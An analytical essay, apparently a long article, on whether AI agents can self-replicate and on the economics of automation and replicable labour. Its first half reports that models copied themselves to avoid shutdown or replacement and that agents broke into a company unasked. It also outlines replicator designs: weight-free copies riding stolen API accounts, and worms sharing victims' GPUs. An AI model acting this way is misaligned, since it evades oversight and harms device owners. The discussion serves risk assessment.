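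Researchers also tested whether a model could spread across a network of eight simulated Android devices that they had left unprotected. GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open model completed the test unless GLM-5.2 directed it. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help, but they didn't use that help well. Gupta (2026), in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns*, reports that models stronger than GLM-5.2 could also complete the simplified test.

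But GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server. It put Llama 3.1 8B, a model about a ninetieth of its size, on each of the eight devices, and Llama could not have continued the process. In von Neumann's terms, GLM-5.2 produced something simpler than itself, as ordinary machines do.

Premise 4, that one system can be both smarter than humans and able to reproduce, looks harder to satisfy after these tests. None of the models that fit on the cheap devices could complete the sequence. Greater ability usually requires a larger model, which fewer machines can hold. The best-equipped of these devices had four gigabytes of memory, so it would take at least 250 of them to hold GLM-5.2, and they would run it extremely slowly.

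Engineers can change both of the things in conflict here, so this conflict is not a contradiction. Palisade's 27-billion-parameter Qwen could do the work and was small enough to copy, provided that the machine receiving it had a good enough chip. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from a smaller model. Anthropic projects that a model of about 30 billion parameters could be capable enough by the end of 2026. The projection extends the past trend of a general index of AI ability, so it is a rough guide to one particular skill. Being capable enough also would not make the model run any faster on a television box.

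Even if the projection is right, the small model would only be able to install itself, which takes far less ability than being smarter than humans. A system that did surpass people would presumably be among the largest models of its time and would need to run on the best-guarded computers. But such a system might also be unusually good at breaking into them. The experiments so far don't show which effect would be stronger.

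They do contain one small example of improvement from one generation to the next. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report, says that the nine-billion-parameter model set itself up successfully 45 per cent of the time, and that the rate rose to between 61 and 84 per cent when each generation passed its notes to the next. The weights stayed the same, so the later copies inherited what earlier ones had learned, something animals can't do through their genes.

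### How fast and how much

Anthropic estimates that at the speed of the television boxes, setting up Qwen3.5-9B would take 28 to 51 hours, and setting up the larger Gemma would take 71 to 150 hours. By comparison, an ordinary worm can reach tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes.

Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of agents' time even at 28 hours each, and treats this as a reason not to be intimidated. That total is the wrong measure of how long the spread would take, because the agents would work at the same time and there would be more of them in every round. Under the very generous assumptions that each copy made another every 28 hours and nobody removed any, one copy would become two million after 21 doublings, or about 25 days.

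A better reason for calm is that hijacking two million devices would give a machine trying to gain power over the world very little computing capacity. Anthropic used the example of Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that had more than two million devices at its peak. If each instance of Gemma needed 15 devices, a botnet of that size could run about 133,000 instances. Together they would produce as much text as roughly 40 of the H100 chips used in data centres, which a small company can rent.

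### Borrowing the intelligence

A replicating agent could avoid the size problem by spreading without the model's weights, a design discussed in the online essay *Personality Self-Replicators*. The agent would copy only its instructions, memories and scaffolding, which are small files that take seconds to send. The copy would be as clever as the original because it would use the same commercial model over the internet. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic also considers this design, with the agent using stolen accounts with AI companies.

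Criminals already steal this kind of access, though for people to use. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that thieves have run up charges of more than $100,000 in a day on a victim's account, and up to $1 million before anyone stopped them. In another case, hijacked devices sent millions of requests to AI models in about 24 hours, until someone cancelled the stolen credentials. A replicator that relied on stolen access would probably end the same way. Pan and colleagues left most closed models out of their study because the copy stops working when the company turns off the server.

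An agent can copy its model to each new machine, which requires a small model or powerful machines, or it can rely on a model hosted by a company, which can cut it off. Researchers at the CleverHans Lab in Toronto built an experimental worm that is partway between the two. Infected machines with good graphics chips run the model and do the reasoning for lightweight agents on weaker devices nearby. Because the worm uses its victims' computers, spreading costs the attacker nothing extra. The researchers ran it only on an isolated network. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who knew of the work but did not take part, told Scientific American that it should be a "wake-up call" for people who design defences.

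This seems more promising than either pure design, but removing one powerful machine would leave all the agents that depend on it unable to reason.

### Doubts from security experts

Network defenders have mostly been less alarmed than the AI companies. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, has pointed out that malicious software has copied itself for decades. The ability to adapt is newer. Mirai, a 2016 botnet, could only take over the limited range of devices its makers had prepared for, whereas the agents in these experiments dealt with machines that nobody had described to them.

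Another common doubt is about file size. An expert interviewed in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* says that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a company's network would probably cause a lot of suspicious traffic, and that one of the most powerful models couldn't currently replicate itself this way. This is convincing for companies that monitor their networks, but less convincing for home networks, where nobody is checking and several gigabytes could easily be a film. Many owners of the boxes in the Kimwolf network had no idea that someone else was using them.

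Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, quotes the security researcher Michael Bailey as saying that a model split over many devices is "not like a worm or a virus". A worm is complete on each machine it infects, whereas a model split into 15 pieces needs all 15 devices to exchange data constantly. To reproduce, it must take over another 15 devices and get them to work together. If an owner unplugs one device, the other 14 may be unable to run the model until they find a replacement. Such a model could still spread, but figures for the spread of ordinary worms are a poor guide to how well it would do.

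Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that running a small model on cheap televisions was no security crisis. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes him as calling the report an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Anthropic sells AI, and a warning about how powerful AI is becoming may help its business. But the company's results are rather modest, and most of the reasons for doubt given here come from its own measurements. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices* reports that the company also acknowledged that no fully autonomous replicator exists yet.

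### Ability and inclination

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers told the system to replicate. Air and colleagues therefore distinguish between whether a system can succeed if it tries and whether it would try, and their study measures only the first. Their success rates exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 in only 4 of 40. If refusals counted as failures, GPT-5.4's success rate would fall from 33 per cent to about 15 per cent.

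There is some evidence that models try to replicate without being directly asked. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Meinke and others, in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning of plans to replace them. In a 2025 study by Zhang and others, more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate when they were under pressure in their work and controlled a group of computers. Pan and colleagues describe a system that came across signs that people meant to shut it down while it was working on an unrelated task, and copied itself to carry on.

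In each case, the researchers had built a situation in which copying was available and useful, so the results are weak evidence about how often it would happen elsewhere. But they do suggest that a model doesn't need something like an animal's urge to breed in order to copy itself, only a goal that another copy would help it reach. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, although they did not spread by copying their weights.

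A model's own inclination to replicate may matter less than it seems, because a person can instruct the model to do it. Someone who wanted to release a replicating agent would choose a model that follows instructions. Help Net Security describes Google's November 2026 findings that criminals and suspected spies were using AI agents to attack real organisations, which suggests that such people would not be hard to find. One set-up found flaws in popular software, wrote the attacks and launched them with no human involved. These agents broke into systems, as a replicator would need to, but there was no sign that they were copying themselves.

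Nobody seems to have publicly reported an AI model spreading by self-replication outside a laboratory by the end of 2026. In November, computer failures hit Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase and American air traffic. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the causes were a network-capacity problem, a software bug and the installation of a router, though the US Homeland Security Secretary repeated a suggestion that superintelligence was responsible.

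The same article quotes a September warning by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a lasting botnet. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Geo News that the likelihood of AI models spreading by themselves is unknown, but neither zero nor guaranteed. Because Amodei gave a time frame, people should be able to judge by September 2027 whether agents have become that capable, even if none has done it.

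## What ordinary automation does

Whether it is fair to call a self-replicating machine smarter than humans "only more automation" depends on what existing machines do. Economists have a fairly exact account of this.

Economists describe automation as machines or software taking over tasks that workers used to do, rather than whole jobs. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output. A job is a bundle of tasks, so a machine can take over one and leave the rest to the worker. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) gives the example of a radiologist, whose job has 27 listed tasks. AI may be better than the radiologist at reading mammograms, but it is not very good at the other 26, such as comforting a worried patient.

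### A loom, a robot and a payroll program

The Jacquard loom of 1801 wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. One surviving set of more than 10,000 cards produces a portrait of Jacquard in black and white silk. Weber (2021) points out in *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs* that programmed looms replaced the intricate skills of master weavers, so early machines replaced more than muscle.

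An industrial robot that fits windscreens repeats a movement that an engineer has programmed. It can't look for the car, but it doesn't need to, because the conveyor stops every car in the same place and the windscreens arrive in the same position. The economist Herbert Simon observed in 1960 that controlling the surroundings is a substitute for flexibility.

Payroll software multiplies hours by wages and subtracts tax. Like a factory machine, it relies on people to prepare its inputs, which they do by entering the right numbers in the right fields on a form.

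Each of these machines does a fixed task in a setting that people have prepared for it. People also design, repair and replace the machines. If fashions change, somebody punches new cards for the loom, and if Parliament changes the tax rate, somebody updates the payroll program. In 1954 the management writer Peter Drucker expected new technology to need "tremendous numbers" of highly skilled people for this kind of work.

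### The task model

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) turned these observations into a theory of which tasks computers would take over. They call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit, programmed rules, regardless of how dull or easy a person finds it. Working out the wages of 5,000 people is routine even though it is hard for a human. Most adults can easily drive through city traffic, but that was not a routine task in 2003. They also separate manual tasks from cognitive ones, which gives four groups.

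| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Calculation, record-keeping, repetitive customer service. Computers replace workers. | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading, managing people. Computers make workers more productive. |
| Manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace workers. | Cleaning, truck driving. Computers have little effect. |

Computers replaced workers in the routine groups because following stored instructions is what computers do, and the price of computing had fallen more than a trillion-fold. Autor and colleagues express the result in an equation:

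Q = (R + C)^(1 − β) × N^β

- Q is total output.
- R is the amount of routine work that people do.
- C is the amount of computing.
- N is the amount of non-routine work that people do.
- β is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much non-routine work matters.

Computing and routine labour can replace each other, so no employer will pay a person more for routine work than the computing to do it would cost. Non-routine labour multiplies their combined contribution, so output falls to zero without it.

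Suppose that β is 0.5 and that the economy starts with 100 units of routine input (R + C) and 100 of non-routine work. Output is 100. If cheap computers raise the routine input to 400, output doubles to 200. In this model, an extra unit of routine work, such as a clerk's, is then worth half what it was, and an extra unit of non-routine work, such as a manager's, is worth twice as much.

To test the theory, Autor and colleagues combined official descriptions of American occupations with employment records from 1960 to 1998. They scored the average worker's tasks against the range of jobs in 1960, so that every kind of task started at 50. By 1998 routine cognitive work had fallen to 44, and non-routine work with other people, such as managing, had risen to 62. The shifts were largest in the industries that computerised fastest, and they were very small in the 1960s, before most offices had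 computers. (Non-routine manual work fell even further, to 41. Much of that fall came in the 1960s, and the model does not try to explain it.)

### Polanyi's paradox

Non-routine work was hard to automate because programmers had to give computers explicit rules, and nobody knew what the rules were. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell," and economists now call this Polanyi's paradox. For example, a person can read a scrawled 7 on a cheque at a glance but would find it very hard to write down how. A 7 has a line across the top and a diagonal stroke, but some people add a bar through the middle, and a hurried 1 can look much the same. Every rule needs exceptions, which need exceptions of their own.

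Engineers could sometimes avoid the problem by changing the task. Autor and colleagues note that a cash machine can't verify a signature or make polite conversation, but it can still dispense cash.

Learning from examples is a more general way round it. Engineers can train a network on many thousands of labelled handwritten digits until it reads nearly all of them correctly. Nobody has to state the rule, which people may be unable to do even afterwards. Autor and colleagues knew about neural networks but wrote that such methods had played little part in the computer revolution up to then, and that very few computer technologies could "solve novel problems or form persuasive arguments". AI systems have since worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 and out-argued champion debaters.

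This method is also limited, because it needs either examples or a way to score the machine's attempts. There are billions of pages of writing to learn from, but few recordings of what an experienced plumber feels through the wrench just before an old pipe cracks. The obstacle is now this lack of recordings rather than the plumber's inability to explain the skill.

### Displacement and new tasks

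People still have jobs even though machines keep taking over tasks. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) explains this with two opposing effects. In the displacement effect, machines take tasks from workers, which reduces labour's share of income. In the reinstatement effect, new tasks appear that people do better than machines, which raises that share again. Brynjolfsson reports that 60 per cent of people now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. Some new occupations, such as punched-card operator, have themselves disappeared.

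Bank tellers show both effects. Autor and colleagues listed the teller's work as routine, and cash machines, which spread from the 1970s, took over much of it. But the number of tellers in the United States did not collapse. Each branch needed fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened more of them. The remaining tellers spent less time counting notes and more time selling loans and dealing with unusual requests.

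From about 2010 the number of tellers fell heavily, as customers began to bank on their phones and banks closed branches. Teller jobs had held up for decades after cash machines took over one of the tellers' tasks, but that depended on customers visiting branches, and phone banking removed their reason to visit. People who cite tellers as proof that automation doesn't destroy jobs often leave out this later decline.

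No economic law makes the two effects balance. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slower employment growth in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement, and slower productivity growth. Young people can train for new occupations, but Weber warns that change can come too fast for people in mid-career. Reinstatement also requires people to be better than machines at the new tasks, which they would not be if machines could do every task.

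### Half a million lines in eleven days

Programming is the best test of whether present AI still fits the 2003 model, since so many programmers use AI. Bun is a tool that runs software written in JavaScript. Its creator wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release each piece of memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes. The language Rust prevents many of these mistakes, but moving Bun to Rust meant translating 535,496 lines of code, which he thought would take three engineers about a year.

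In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how AI agents did the rewrite in 11 days in May. Up to about 64 agents worked at once, using an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. One agent translated a file, and two others looked for reasons the translation was wrong. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not neutral. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) provided some outside confirmation that the result works when he found the Rust version of Bun running in his own copy of Anthropic's coding tool.

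Part of this work was close to routine, because Sumner and Claude first wrote a guide for turning common Zig patterns into Rust. But nobody had a complete set of rules for working out how long the program would need each piece of data, so the agents had to judge that from context. Most of the 19 known faults that the translation introduced came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently, so translating them by simple rules gives the wrong result.

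In other ways the project looks quite like a car factory. Bun already had a set of tests that made more than a million checks, written in a language that worked with both versions. The tests made the agents' surroundings predictable enough for them to succeed, as a conveyor does for a factory robot. Sumner tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448, and he spent most of the 11 days watching for problems. About two minutes into the full run, the agents began to interfere with one another's work, and he had their instructions changed. At the end he decided the new version was good enough to adopt.

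### More code than software

One spectacular project is weak evidence about ordinary programming. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next.

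Tools that suggest code as the developer types raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50 per cent, and the number of finished releases by 30 per cent.

The gap between 180 and 30 is slightly misleading. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not estimate how agents that work alone affect releases, because these agents cannot release software directly. Comparing 140 with 30 is fairer, and the gap is still large.

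Demirer and colleagues explain it by human bottlenecks. People still have to review the code, combine it with other people's and decide when to release it, and they haven't become much faster at this. The researchers estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25, which is low. To see what this implies, suppose that one stage of the work gives AI code (X) and human effort (H) equal weight:

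Output = (½ × X^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

If code (X) and human effort (H) both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21 per cent, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26 per cent. After the first doubling, more code adds almost nothing until somebody speeds up the human part.

Even the extra releases may have brought little benefit. More new apps appeared on three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them. The data don't show whether the new apps are poor or people just take time to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits could be greater.

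*Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) similarly estimates that AI writes 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States but has increased code contributions by only 3.6 per cent. That increase is much smaller than the GitHub figures, which cover only developers who had adopted the tools.

These results fit what the task model predicts when machines take over one task and people keep the others. But the reason people keep them has changed. In 2003, people reviewed code because nobody could write rules for doing it. On the Bun project, agents reviewed the code line by line, so the bottleneck elsewhere may be partly a matter of trust and habit, which can change faster than a technical limit.

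### The gap for young workers

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, it should show up in payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examined monthly records for 3.5 to 5 million American employees, up to June 2026, and found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample had risen about 6 per cent overall since November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

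Workers aged 22 to 25 were the exception. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent below where it would have been if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 per cent a year earlier. It arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed them. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

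Fortune (2026) reports that critics objected as soon as the first version of the study appeared in August 2025. Interest rates had risen sharply since 2022, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, so a slump in hiring might have had nothing to do with AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations and when they allow for remote work.

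Other doubts are harder to answer. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for how much education each occupation requires. That could mean graduates are having a bad few years for some other reason, or that AI affects these occupations more because formal education teaches much of what AI has learned from text. Some of the gap also appeared before ChatGPT, and it is larger in these payrolls than in national surveys. The researchers call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

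AI fits the details better than interest rates do. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain. AI seems likely to have caused some of the gap, but nobody has shown how much.

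The study also finds a new divide in employment. Young people's employment has fallen in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers' employment has grown faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. Polanyi's distinction therefore still matters, but whether knowledge has been written down now matters more than whether people can state it as rules.

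### How far AI has spread

Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of American workers use AI. These surveys count a worker who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email, so they don't show that half of firms have reorganised their work around AI. MIT's *Humans in the Loop* (2026), which draws on interviews and workshops with more than fifty companies, describes more limited uses. Companies tried to speed up annoying chores that kept people from the work they valued. They also used AI to summarise what several kinds of expert might say, so that one person could take on a project. In both cases the company gave AI some of the tasks and kept the worker.

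The Future Skills Centre's *Artificial intelligence and employment* concludes that AI will probably spread at about the same rate as earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, with similar effects on employment. AI adoption so far is consistent with that, but it is better evidence of how quickly companies change than of what the machines can do.

### What still holds

In 2003, whether a task was routine was a good guide to whether a computer could do it, but it no longer is. AI systems now write legal prose, persuade strangers and translate half a million lines of code without following rules that somebody wrote down. A better guide today is whether the task has plenty of recorded examples to learn from or an easy way to check the result.

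Several other features of ordinary automation have survived:

- People usually choose the task. Sumner decided that Bun should be in Rust and what would count as success. The agents that broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to are a warning that this can fail.
- Machines do much better in a prepared setting. A large set of tests is a preparation of this kind, and most human work has nothing like it.
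- The tasks that people keep still limit the gains, as they do for software releases.
- People supply the machines. They design the models, repair the set-up when agents get in one another's way, and build the computers that the agents run on. A company that wants twice as many agents at work has to find twice as much computing power, and so far it gets this from an industry that employs a great many people.

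## What changes when the worker can be manufactured

A mill owner who wants to double production can order more looms, but has to hire weavers away from other jobs or train new ones, and raising a new person takes most of twenty years. Economists who study growth therefore usually treat the number of workers as something that investment can't change. A machine that could do any job would remove that limit if factories could make it in any number. Labour would then be replicable, meaning that the supply of workers would grow with investment, as the supply of looms does.

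*Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a set of slides from the Joint Vienna Institute, compares this change with earlier shifts in what limits production. Before industrialization, land was the bottleneck, and labour was reproducible in that population grew until the land could feed no more people. Industrialization made capital reproducible and left labour as the bottleneck. If AI could do all human work, labour would be reproducible again, without anyone having to raise children.

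### Doubling the machines

Economists often describe a whole economy with one equation:

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

- Y is total output.
- K is capital, meaning machines, buildings and equipment.
- L is the number of workers.
- A is the general level of technology.
- 0.3 is capital's share, roughly the part of national income that goes to the owners of capital.

If the number of workers stays the same, doubling the machines raises output by about 23 per cent (a factor of 2^0.3). The second hundred looms add less than the first hundred because the same weavers have to mind them all. Doubling output with machines alone would take about ten times as many machines.

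Suppose such an economy starts with one unit of capital and produces one unit of output a year. It spends half its output on new machines, and a tenth of its machines wear out each year. After ten years, output has risen by about 60 per cent. It eventually levels off at about double its starting level, because by then all the new machines are replacing old ones.

Now suppose that machines do all the work. Two identical factories with no staff make twice as much as one, so doubling the machines doubles output. The equation becomes Y = A × K, which economists call the AK model, and the growth rate is

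growth = s × A − δ

Here s is the share of output that goes into new machines, A is a machine's yearly output as a fraction of its own cost, and δ is the share of machines that wear out each year. With the same numbers as before (s = 0.5, A = 1 and δ = 0.1), output grows 40 per cent a year and the growth doesn't slow down. Output doubles about every two years and is 29 times as high after ten years.

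Growth now depends on how quickly the value of a machine's output matches the price of a copy. When A is 1, this takes a year. If it took three months, growth would be 190 per cent a year. If it took five years, there would be no growth, because the reinvested half of the output would only just cover the wear.

So the AK model doesn't guarantee an explosion. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use fairly ordinary figures for the American economy, with 20 per cent of output invested, 5 per cent of capital wearing out each year, and $2.50 of capital for each dollar of yearly output. These figures make A equal to 0.4 and growth 3 per cent, an unremarkable rate. Much faster growth would require machines to pay for themselves faster than today's capital does, or their owners to reinvest much more.

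In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) project growth of 18 per cent a year once machines can do everything. Their machines take two years to pay for themselves, and people choose to save more than half of output because returns are so high. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) likewise treats the cost of an AI that can flexibly replace one worker as a key number. Binder's estimate that an economy run by machines could double in one to two years is probably the best evidence so far on how quickly such machines could pay for themselves.

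### One education for every copy

Training a second doctor takes as long as training the first, but a developer trains a model once and every copy has the same skills.

Two rules of thumb for estimating the number of arithmetic operations, such as a multiplication or addition, show how large the effect could be. N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text.

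- Training takes about 6 × N × D operations.
- Running the model takes about 2 × N operations for each token.

Running the model takes about 2 operations per weight for each token, because each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each weight, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the model.

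Training a model with N parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 90 trillion × N operations. Generating a token takes 2 × N operations, so the same amount of computing could generate 45 trillion tokens, whatever the model's size.

Suppose a person thinks at 10 tokens a second for 2,000 working hours a year. That makes 72 million tokens a year, so 45 trillion tokens amount to about 625,000 worker-years. If training took three months, the developer could use the same chips for the next three months to run the equivalent of 2.5 million full-time workers.

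The calculation assumes, above all, that the model can do the job. Its weakest assumption is that a machine's token is worth as much as a person's. Ten tokens a second is about seven words, which is faster than people normally speak, so the rate overstates human output. But AI agents may write out long chains of reasoning, reread the same files and check each other's work. If an agent used a hundred tokens for every one that a person needed, the total would fall to 6,250 worker-years. The calculation also leaves out the computation needed to process what the model reads, the extra arithmetic that long documents require, and the lower efficiency with which chips often generate text compared with training.

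If the training computation cost $300 million, the same amount of computing would cost about $480 per worker-year. The rewriting of Bun gives a rough check on that figure. At public prices, the agents cost $165,000 for an estimated three engineer-years of work, or $55,000 per engineer-year, more than a hundred times as much. The public price includes the company's overheads and any profit, and the agents did a lot of checking. Even so, $55,000 is less than many software engineers earn, and the project didn't have to wait for another engineer to be trained.

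### Who does the new work

The new tasks that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe protect workers only while people do them better than machines. A loom couldn't learn to repair looms, so people did the repairs. A machine that learns unfamiliar tasks as well as people do could take on a new task as soon as it appeared, and once one copy had learned it, the others would need only that copy's notes or updated weights.

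The economist Manuel Trajtenberg described this worry well before ChatGPT. In *AI as the next GPT* (Trajtenberg, 2017), where "GPT" means general-purpose technology, x is the percentage of workers AI displaces and y is the percentage employed in new occupations. Earlier technologies had a large y, but he reported a widespread view that AI would presumably do most of the new tasks too. Exley (2026), in *Why Capitalism Can't Survive AI, Part 1*, writes more bluntly that when AI makes new companies possible, "AI will staff them from day one."

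Exley expects this within a few years, which goes well beyond the evidence, since American payrolls showed no widespread job losses up to June 2026. But his argument doesn't depend on the dates. Korinek and Suh support it by dividing jobs into much smaller pieces than economists usually do. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI models, seemed new when it appeared, but it consists of deciding what result one wants, writing a draft, reading the output and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before. If every new job rearranges old abilities, a machine with those abilities will be able to do it.

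Some jobs may survive because people want a person to do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In their model, wages can keep growing if there are enough such jobs. But they doubt that all of these jobs would last, because it might be hard to defend leaving trials to human judges if machines were demonstrably fairer.

### Trading with a better worker

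Economists have a well-known reason to think people would still find work beside machines that were better at everything. In the early nineteenth century, David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them makes every product more efficiently. In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a version in which people trade with ants. The ants are small and weak, but people might still gain by leaving some jobs to them because people's own time is valuable.

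Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 20 reports or design four gardens, while a person can write one report or design one garden. The machine is better at both, but it gives up five reports for each garden it designs, while the person gives up only one. If the person designs a garden and exchanges it for three reports, both are better off. This argument, known as comparative advantage, is correct.

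The theory doesn't determine how much the person earns. If an hour of the machine's time costs $2, including the chips and the electricity, and the machine can do four gardens in that hour, each garden costs 50 cents. No customer will then pay a person more than 50 cents for one. The theory is still right that the person should choose gardening, because it pays 50 cents an hour and writing reports pays 10 cents.

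The person would do much better if machines were scarce. If an hour of machine time sold for $200, the person could charge up to $50 for a garden. But if that hour costs only $2 to provide, investors build more machines until the price falls. This could not happen in Ricardo's example of trade between England and Portugal, because neither country could be manufactured.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, turns this into a general result. (He is a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, which he discloses.) Once machines can do all the work and computing power is plentiful, he finds that

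wage ≤ value of a unit of computing × units of computing needed to do the same work

People earn the most by choosing the work that takes a machine the most computing, like the gardens in the example. Restrepo also explains why machines end up doing some of that work too. If they only wrote reports, the supply of reports would keep growing while the supply of gardens stayed fixed. In an economy that needs both, it would eventually be worth using some machines for gardens. Similarly, in trade theory, a very large country may make both products and set the price at which a small one has to sell. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about workers whom AI can fully replace. Wherever firms use both, the workers' price has to equal the AI's.

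Nobody knows how low the limit would be. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers could perform about 10^21 in early 2023. On those figures, the computers could have replaced at most 100,000 people. But a model with 400 billion weights that writes 10 tokens a second needs only 8 × 10^12 operations a second, less than a thousandth of the lowest estimate for a brain. Either such a model does much less than a whole person's work, or the work requires much less computation than a brain performs. If the work requires as much as the brain estimates suggest, wages could stay high for a long time because replacing people would take so many chips.

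In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise for a long time before they fall, so good wages partway through automation are poor evidence about how it will end. In one example, there are enough machines to do ten times as much work as all the people. As machines learn more tasks, wages climb steeply, because the tasks that only people can do become more valuable. Once machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks, wages start to fall, and they lose about 85 per cent of their value because too many people are competing for too few remaining tasks. When machines can do 10/11 of all tasks, a worker earns only what a machine earns for the same work, even though machines still can't do the last eleventh.

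Korinek and Suh find that wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough for investment to keep up. A government could deliberately slow automation, but in their simulation the economy eventually loses almost all the output it could have had.

Restrepo is more optimistic about total wages. He imagines moving some of the workforce to a zone without AI, where they would work as people did before and produce as much. If workers as a group earned less than that outside the zone, the economy could raise its output by moving them, and an efficient economy would already have done so. Total wages therefore can't fall below their old level, although their share of income shrinks towards zero. Some individuals could still lose badly. The argument also requires computing and human skill to be the only scarce resources, and Restrepo says it fails if people in the zone have to compete with the machines'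 owners for land and energy.

### Bottleneck tasks

The growth arithmetic so far assumes that the machines can do every task. The main objection is that they may not be able to, and that the few tasks they can't do would then hold back all the others.

Suppose 100 people build houses. Each house requires ten tasks, and each task takes the same amount of labour. If machines take over nine of the tasks at no cost, all 100 people can move to the tenth, where 10 worked before, and finish ten times as many houses. Adding more machines won't raise output further. If people had to do only a hundredth of the work, output could rise at most a hundredfold.

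The tenfold ceiling depends on using the tasks in fixed proportions. If builders can make up for a shortage of one task by doing more of another, the ceiling is higher. In Korinek and Suh's equations, it is about 27-fold when the elasticity of substitution is 0.3, and 100-fold when it is 0.5. A ceiling remains as long as the elasticity is below 1.

Aghion, Jones and Jones made bottleneck tasks central to the economics of AI in a 2019 book chapter, though they accepted that growth could explode if machines did all the work of producing both goods and ideas. Charles Jones has since developed the point under the name "weak links". In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), he observes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Computers can do sums very fast, but he points out that a person still has to decide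 which sums are worth doing.

Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at half of today's paid work, roughly the half that someone could do from home on a computer. With an elasticity of 0.3, output would rise by less than a fifth. The gain is so small partly because the calculation assumes that nothing else changes. In the housing example, this would mean leaving 90 of the 100 builders idle instead of moving them to the tenth task.

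Their simulations of the future do let people move, and they also let automation speed up research. If machines keep improving at the rate they have in American business as a whole, incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent higher than they would have been on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. The model is no longer a useful guide once incomes are infinite, but the result does show the direction of the trend.

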